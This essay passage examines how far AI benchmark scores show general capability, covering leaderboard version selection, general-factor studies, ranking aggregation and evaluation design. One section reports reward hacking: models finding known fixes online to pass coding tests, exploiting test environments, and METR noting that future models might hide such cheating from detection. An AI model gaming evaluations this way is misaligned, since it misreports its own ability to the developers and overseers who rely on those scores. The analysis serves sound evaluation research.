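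That reply is reasonable if the aim is to find a model that people enjoy talking to, but weaker if the rating is supposed to represent general ability. A company that tries 27 versions may end up with the one whose tone and answer length voters like most, even if it is no better at mathematics or medicine. In that case, the votes would be honest and the rating accurate, but the result would not support claim 3.

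Fresh votes also cannot help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because the model they could download seemed worse. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the dispute. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

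This is a more basic failure than overfitting. The published rating came from a different model than the one Meta released, so it did not establish even claim 1, success on the test itself, for the released model.

After the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes address the part of the problem that comes from luck, but companies can still choose the version that best suits the Arena's voters.

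### Models that find the answers or exploit the scoring

In all these cases, people distorted the scores. Recent models can also distort their own scores during a test, by finding a way to pass that its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

Tests like SWE-bench Pro are especially vulnerable to models looking up the answers, because every bug in them has already been fixed and the fix is usually online. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes programming software. An automated reviewer read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found the known fix on the web or in the project's stored history instead of working it out. When Jain blocked most internet access and removed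 the history, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The two results together show that the model often looked up answers it did not need. If it found the repair in 63% of its successes, it did so for about 55% of all the problems, yet its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look repairs up. It must have been able to solve roughly three-quarters of the problems whose repairs it had found, assuming the restrictions removed nothing else useful. They may also have blocked online documentation that programmers normally use, in which case the model's own ability was higher still.

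Even so, the effect on comparisons between models was large. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test with several programming languages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under the usual conditions. Under the stricter ones, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, and about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Opus 4.6 had hardly used the known repairs, so restricting access to them lowered its score by less than a point.

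Cursor sells a model that competes with Anthropic's, so its findings should be treated with caution. But Jain reports an even larger drop for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and the drops for OpenAI's models were generally smaller. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from their test files. Epoch AI had already done the same in its own tests of SWE-bench Verified and blocked network access, so its scores should be free of this problem, though they may still reflect what the models remembered from training.

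When a model breaks the rules, the evaluator has to decide how to count the result, and the choice can determine the score. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test contains more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model exploited weaknesses in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

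| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could with most of the repairs it looked up. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks and made the interval too wide to be useful.

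The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits someone who gives a model a ten-hour task and wants it done within the rules. It is less suitable for judging what the model is capable of, which was METR's main concern. For that, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

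METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and Jain saw more attempts when he told the model to keep working without stopping. A cheating rate, like a score, therefore describes a model under a particular set of instructions. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is honest. METR notes that if future models show far less of this behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

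## Statistical studies of whether scores on different tests rise together

The best statistical case that benchmarks measure something general is that models which do well on one test also tend to do well on very different ones, since luck or cheating can more easily inflate one score than twenty. When Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, although one paragraph of Epoch's page swaps these two figures. If each benchmark measured only skill at its own problems, a coding score would do little to predict a mathematics score.

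Some of these pairs may have as few as five models in common. With five models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single pair.

### How researchers extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now look for a general factor in the scores of AI models, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. An invented table of four models and three tests illustrates the method:

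| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 |

The average on every test is 60. To correlate mathematics with coding, we multiply each model's distance from the mathematics average by its distance from the coding average and add up the results, which gives (−20)(−10) + (−10)(−20) + (10)(20) + (20)(10) = 800. The squared distances in each column add up to 1,000, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Law has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two tests.

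Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 0.57 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.59 for law, so this first component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 91% of the total variance. In general, if *K* tests all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the first component's share is

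[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation in each test's scores that no other test shares, so the percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how capable they are. If we halved every score in the table, the correlations and the 91% would stay the same. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have even reported a general factor in mice. He also separates the statistical regularity, which he calls psychometric *g*, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Finding the regularity does not establish that such a capacity exists.

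### General factors in language models

The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly reflected accumulated knowledge and showed little about reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to studies not meeting the preconditions for factor analysis, including a broad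 enough choice of tests.

Later studies have also found one large dimension. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered ten widely used benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested smaller open models on language, science, medicine and mathematics. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main tests.

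| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In studies of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores. The figures for models are higher, but a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models will produce high correlations, much as a sample of five-year-olds and adults would on almost any set of school tests. The higher figures therefore do not mean that models are more generally intelligent than people.

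### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what one dimension leaves out

If one dimension captures most of the variation in scores, a single number can summarise many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks on this principle. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch relies on overlaps in which tests the models took. If models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one, B's two results let Epoch place A and C on the same scale. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. New tests can therefore replace saturated ones while newer models remain comparable with older ones.

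The index assumes a single dimension, so a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it excels in its own field. The index predicts models' scores on individual benchmarks well, which supports the assumption. But in a separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch found variation that a single dimension did not explain. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Epoch filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they were.

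The second component was only borderline significant. Models ranked high on it if they did well at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest came from OpenAI. Epoch therefore called this component "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's known focus on software agents.

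Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce similar data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since work on agents did not also make models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated test follow the general dimension, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

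Other studies also find patterns that the general factor does not explain. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four dimensions of ability and finds that mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning depended more on the size of the model. Krakauer removed the first component from his five tests and found that competition mathematics scores still correlated with graduate-level science scores, and school arithmetic scores with coding scores.

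Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations turned negative once the first component was removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as evidence of specialisation. Most of this result follows from arithmetic. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders for each model must then add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whether or not any model is specialised.

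### What else could make scores rise together

One alternative explanation is that newer models are better at everything because developers keep improving everything. Suppose models A and B in the table date from 2023, and C and D from 2026. The general factor would then come entirely from the difference between the two years. Subtracting each year's average on each test lowers the correlation between mathematics and coding from 0.8 to −1 and leaves law uncorrelated with either.

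Real models do much better on this check. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. All ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one test therefore tend to do so on others. However, the sample has only nineteen models, and companies that release models in the same month may have very different budgets.

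Kearns offers a related explanation, arguing that the general factor is largely a proxy for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In his data, the average rank correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. The largest dimension's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%, which is still about the share found in people. Parameter count also accounted for a little under half of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor.

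Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and the dominant factor split into three parts. The same split appeared in a version that left size out, so it doesn't show that size produced the general factor. Both versions adjusted for the way scores flatten out near chance level and near 100%, which suggests that the number of factors depends partly on this technical choice.

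If adding parameters and training data makes a model better at law, coding and mathematics alike, that improvement is general and has a known cause. Explaining high scores by model size therefore doesn't count against general ability in the way that explaining them by leaked answers does. But the factor may reflect resources more than a better way of learning. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the main dimension rose with the amount of computation used in training.

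Tests that draw on the same skills could also produce a general factor without any general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about people in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 separate skills, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. If each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 55% of the variance in scores. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and benchmarks overlap in the skills they need, so benchmark scores may be correlated for a similar reason. A model with most of the 1,000 skills would still be broadly competent and do well on many new tests, but its success on any one of them would depend on which skills that test needed.

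The choice of tests matters for the same reason. Benchmark designers share ideas about what is worth measuring and tend to prefer short problems with checkable answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure both as evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### When developers start to aim at the tests

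Goodhart's law suggests that a correlation may weaken once developers aim at a test. Krakauer found such a decline across four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. He links the change to models trained for long chains of reasoning.

The later group contained only four models, so the first component had to account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were, and one unusual model could change the result greatly. Saturation might also explain the decline. When all the models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences come more from chance and faulty questions, and these differences do not carry over to other tests. When Krakauer instead added models one by one, the first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

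Zhang and colleagues offer stronger evidence that unequal preparation weakens the correlation and equal preparation restores it. They ranked their 61 models on 24 benchmarks, then trained a copy of every model on each benchmark's training set and ranked the models again. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of pairs ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. The first component's share rose from 70% to 86%.

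For the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on the same tests, with a method that needs no training examples.

The extra training itself could have produced this agreement, so Zhang and colleagues checked it against a measure no developer had targeted. They tested how well the models predicted text published on Wikipedia and two other sites in 2025, after the models' release. The base models' ranking on this text before any extra training largely matched their benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. This is probably the best evidence that the scores reflect some general ability.

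The study is limited by the models it tested. The largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, which makes agreement between tests more likely, and none had more than 14 billion. The method also measures how a model performs after training on a task, which is close to Chollet's idea of learning ability, rather than how it performs as released.

### Combining many tests into one ranking

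People often want to combine many tests into a single ranking of models. A strong general factor would make this easy, because most tests would put the models in a similar order. Where the orders differ, the ranking depends on how the tests are combined. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares the problem to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

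Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, so A ranks first. Then a weak model, C, joins the ranking. C comes last on the three tests that A wins. On the other two, B comes first, C second and A last. If first place earns two points and second place one, A gets six points, B seven and C two. B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that the method puts A above B whenever every voter does, that its order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and that no single voter always determines the result.

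Averaging the scores instead of the ranks stops C from affecting how A and B compare, but the result then depends on the scale of each test. Suppose A leads by three points on each of four tests and B leads by ten on the fifth, a multiple-choice test with four options. A has the higher average. If the organisers adjust the fifth test so that guessing earns 0% instead of 25%, B's lead on it grows to 13.3 points, and B moves ahead.

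Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that the more the tests disagreed, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to trivial changes. This is a problem for supporting claim 4, success on tasks in general, because such a broad claim needs varied tests. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the top models. By contrast, rankings of image models on single tests replicated well on new data.

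Arrow's theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, but real tests may produce only some of them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds a "single-peaked" structure in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each test, models rank lower the further they are to either side of the top model. Majority voting among an odd number of such tests always gives a consistent order. But a consistent ranking can still be a poor guide to how models perform on work unlike any of the tests.

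### Scores and results outside tests

The factor studies compare test scores only with other test scores. In people, *g* also predicts job performance, education and health. If the general factor in models similarly predicted results outside testing, that would be much better evidence that it matters than correlations between tests.

A partial comparison comes from software, where maintainers who reviewed code for METR would have rejected many repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, puts the share at almost half and concludes that developers can raise the scores without getting more code accepted. A high rejection rate alone does not show this. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing repairs, the scores would overstate every model's ability, but a model with twice the score would still produce twice as many acceptable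 repairs. Reed would need evidence that the number of accepted repairs stops rising as scores rise.

Some rejections may also result from missing instructions rather than a lack of ability. People often revise their code after a first review, so a fair comparison would let models do the same and measure how often maintainers reject fixes written by people.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity across the economy by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from AI, and find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast from 2025, and firms may gain little from a capable system because of its cost, legal risk, or the time it takes to reorganise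 work. It would be stronger evidence if firms had given models a task under good conditions and the models had failed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a more direct test from medicine, in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it should need is probably using some other clue, which may be absent with real patients.

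### The exchange in *Nature*

In 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Chen and colleagues arguing that AI has already reached general intelligence because it performs well across a broad range of tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in a short reply, also published in *Nature*, that this case relies largely on benchmark results and counts success in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, as evidence. The essay's argument is appealing because we judge other people's intelligence by what they do in many situations, without examining the mechanisms in their brains, and it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine.

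Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that a general intelligence would probably score well on benchmarks, but deny that scoring well shows general intelligence. They argue first that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and that developers increasingly train on the tests or on close imitations of them. They say general intelligence has historically meant flexible competence in new and changing conditions, which such tests hardly measure. They also point out that a simple chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges.

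Their second argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among new pictures, but nobody concludes that they reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

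The first argument is stronger because better tests could settle it. If models kept succeeding in conditions nobody had prepared them for, the critics would have to give up much of their case. The second argument fits poorly with Legg and Hutter's definition, which the critics themselves cite and under which even a lookup table could score highly. Under that definition, a different mechanism matters only if it leads to failures somewhere. The news experiment did reveal such a failure, misplaced confidence, which a better scoring rule could penalise.

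A general factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, which supports the idea of a broad ability. It would not settle the dispute, because it doesn't show whether the best model has enough of that ability to count as generally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues conclude. The two sides also set that level differently, with one accepting wide success on existing tasks and the other requiring reliability on new ones.

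### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid the argument about intelligence by measuring how widely a model succeeds. They define a model's generality as

E(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

where f_M(t) is model M's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. This requires neither a fixed list of important tasks nor a hidden property called intelligence. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One who prepares a robot only for handball and badminton may find that it fails at polo, while one who aims at average performance across all three has to deal with polo too.

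They support the proposal by comparing ARC-AGI with Chatbot Arena. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI's puzzles do not necessarily get better ratings from Chatbot Arena's voters. This is a reason not to use the puzzles to predict which model people will prefer, but either measure could still track a broad ability imperfectly.

Dhar and colleagues also prove that evaluating on *n* related tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about performance on further tasks by a factor of about √*n*. With 25 tasks, the margin of error would be about a fifth as wide. The proof assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from Q, whereas benchmark designers choose tasks they find interesting and easy to mark. Somebody also has to choose Q. A hospital and a games company would choose different ones and might rank the same two models differently. The proposal at least makes that choice explicit instead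 of leaving it hidden in the word "intelligence".

An average also hides where a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure based on difficulty. They plot a model's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely its successes are spread, and treat a small spread as a sign of generality. A model that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it would count as more general than one with the same number of successes scattered over easy and hard tasks.

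On its own, this second measure can favour weak models. Under its formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder gets a generality score about 11 times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. Evaluators would have to report the score together with the level of difficulty the model can handle.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Reed argues that if an AI improved itself against benchmarks in an isolated data centre, its scores would rise but its abilities would not carry over to the outside world, so it would only appear to become general. Some people expect instead that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly improve itself until it surpasses people at everything.

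First, he thinks models improve by practising particular tasks, not by gaining general ability. As evidence, he points to the company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building a training environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Second, developers lack records of most kinds of work. Models can learn programming from the large amount of code on the web, but for running a company the web mostly offers descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without the games. Third, he doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them, so a laboratory with no customers could judge whether a new model was better only by its own tests.

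Reed considers the objection that an isolated AI could invent a method for learning quickly on the job and so would not need to practise beforehand. He replies that the AI would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

The first step is the weakest. It describes Epoch's contingent world, but the correlations that remain after adjusting for date and size suggest that practice on separate tasks does not fully explain the pattern. After Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which also counts against a strict version of the claim, though the model may have practised on similar games. The third step is more convincing for tasks that depend on how people respond, such as managing staff, than for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without contact with customers.

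Reed does not rule out superhuman AI, but he expects it to depend on gradual use and data collection in the real world, which AI companies already do. He therefore disagrees with the forecasters mainly about speed and secrecy. A stronger general factor would not refute him, because scores on a laboratory's tests could keep rising together while all the tests became worse guides to what its models can do elsewhere.

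## What each evaluation design can and cannot establish

Scores can rise together on many tests and still poorly predict performance elsewhere. Much depends on how people choose the problems and run the tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

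Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested idea, such as "harmlessness". Only 17.1% drew any of their problems at random from a defined set of tasks, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Another 12.3% used only data that was readily available. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results.

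Random sampling matters because the usual standard error assumes it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers. Adding more AIME problems would reduce the standard error but would not fix this problem.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed moderately, with a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

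*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and gaming of scores. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. The reviewers searched specifically for work that criticises benchmarks, so their review can show what goes wrong with benchmarks but not how often it happens.

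### What construct validity requires

In one of the review's examples, a program appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program had learned to detect the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

Overfitting in the narrow sense does not explain this failure. New X-rays from the same hospitals would show drains about as often as the old ones, so the program would probably keep its high score and claim 2, success on new problems of the same kind, would hold. But doctors need to find collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who have no drain. The test lacked construct validity because it measured how well the program recognised treated patients, while people took it to measure how well it recognised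 the condition. Finding the problem required noticing the drains or trying the program on untreated patients, and keeping the images secret or adding thousands more would not have helped.

A benchmark's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They want more explanation when it is used to measure logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation. They suggest, among other things, letting the model answer with an expression such as 3 × (12 + 5), which the marking program then calculates, so that an arithmetic error no longer counts as a failure of reasoning.

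Another check is to compare how a benchmark and other tests rank models. Tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should produce less similar ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, may partly reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so they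 may be presenting better reasoning as reduced bias.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as tests within each group correlated with each other. A general factor would produce the same pattern, and they did not remove one before comparing them. Their result on answer formats is more useful to test designers. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format was associated with about twice as much extra correlation as a shared subject. The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers marked by a language model. An average over many tests in one format may therefore partly measure skill with that format.

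### Seven designs and the claims they support

The table lists ways evaluators can make a score harder to inflate or easier to interpret. For each, it gives the strongest claim that a good result can support on its own, provided the marking is sound.

| Design | What a good result supports | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set, used repeatedly | Claim 2 | Leaks, or repeated feedback from scores | Outsiders cannot check the problems |
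| Problems written after training ended | Claim 2 | Close copies of old problems, or a change in difficulty | New problems for each generation of models |
| Problems generated by a program | Claim 2, for that program's problems | Training on the program's output | A narrow range of problems |
| Sealed test, used once | Claim 2, with the fewest doubts | A second use, or a poor choice of problems | A new test for every comparison |
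| Problems that current models fail | Claim 1, and progress on known weaknesses | Chance failures and faulty answer keys | Trials with people, to show that the problems are fair |
| Equal preparation before comparison | Which model does better after the same training | Extra training too brief to remove earlier advantages | Training every model, with access to its parameters |
| Unfamiliar interactive tasks | Claim 2, and some support for claim 3 | Practice on similar tasks | Designing tasks, recruiting players and running long tests |

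None of these designs by itself supports claim 4, success on tasks in general. They don't establish construct validity either, because a sealed set of X-rays could still contain many chest drains, which a model could rely on instead of detecting the condition being tested.

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, although the test can still saturate. It doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, which requires only scores. Secrecy also makes errors in the test harder to find, whereas OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-bench because its problems were public. Readers also need to know who paid for a private test and who has seen it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

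When problems have known dates, evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later. A gradual change in difficulty might explain a small drop, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

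LiveBench continually draws its problems from recent sources, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies. This protects against leaks only until developers train new models on data that includes the problems. Even without leaks, evaluators have to replace tests often. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast transcript, suggests that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two.

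A program can generate an unlimited number of problems and vary features that a human exam keeps fixed, such as the size of the numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend this method for keeping tests up to date. But developers can train on the generator's output, and the resulting skill may not carry over to real data, as with the SeqCoder models.

A sealed test protects best against overfitting if developers finish their systems before anyone runs the test and nobody reuses it. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warned against assuming that results on so few datasets would predict performance in all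 real-world uses.

Participating developers will receive detailed results. These help them improve their models, but a developer who submits a series of models can also learn from the scores. To keep the strongest protection, NIST would have to limit submissions or use new data for each round.

Choosing problems because current models fail them keeps a test difficult, but it distorts the score. Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 problems, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 300 half the time. In one run, it fails about 250. If an examiner builds a new test from those 250, the model starts with a score of 0% on it. On a second run, the same model will solve about 75 of them, or 30%, without having improved. The share of faulty problems also rises. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the original 1,000 problems and the model fails all 20, they go from 2% of the test to 8%.

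This kind of selection can also change what the test measures. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, a forum post by Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, argues that ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, favours human-like perception because its makers looked for tasks that were especially hard for models. Their evidence is anecdotal and they promote a test of their own, but their point about the human comparison is stronger. The claim that a panel of people scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average person solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and could skip any that looked hard.

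Equal preparation shows which model does better after the same training. This removes much of the advantage a developer gains from practising on similar tasks, as the experiment with 56 language models showed. Outsiders can rarely use the method on leading commercial models because the developers keep the parameters private. Someone choosing a finished product also may not care how a rival would have done with more practice.

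Unfamiliar interactive tasks come closest to testing claim 3 (success on other kinds of task) because the system has to discover the rules as it acts. Their value declines as developers build similar tasks for training. Evaluators can slow this decline by inventing tasks that differ from one another and from earlier tests, but each task then takes more work to design and try out on people.

### A guarantee from 300 random tasks

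Random sampling can provide a guarantee that requires no theory of how a system works. Suppose a bank wants a program to send each customer's letter to the right department. It has a file of 40,000 letters from last year. After the program is complete, the bank draws 300 letters at random, and the program sorts them all correctly. If it failed on 1% of the letters in the file, the probability of a perfect result would be

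0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A higher failure rate would make a perfect result less likely. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the program missorts less than about 1% of the letters in the file. For *n* tasks without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 letters sorted without a mistake would lower it to 0.1%. One mistake would raise the limit for the 300 letters to about 1.6%.

The guarantee covers only the file, so it does not apply to next year's letters, to emails or to another bank's customers. A lookup table containing all 40,000 letters would pass the test, and the guarantee would hold for it, even though it could not sort any new letters.

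The 1% limit also does not apply to each type of letter separately. Suppose 200 of the letters report a death and the program missorts every one. Its overall failure rate is still only 0.5%, and a sample of 300 letters has about a 22% chance of including none of them. If these letters matter most, the bank should sample them separately.

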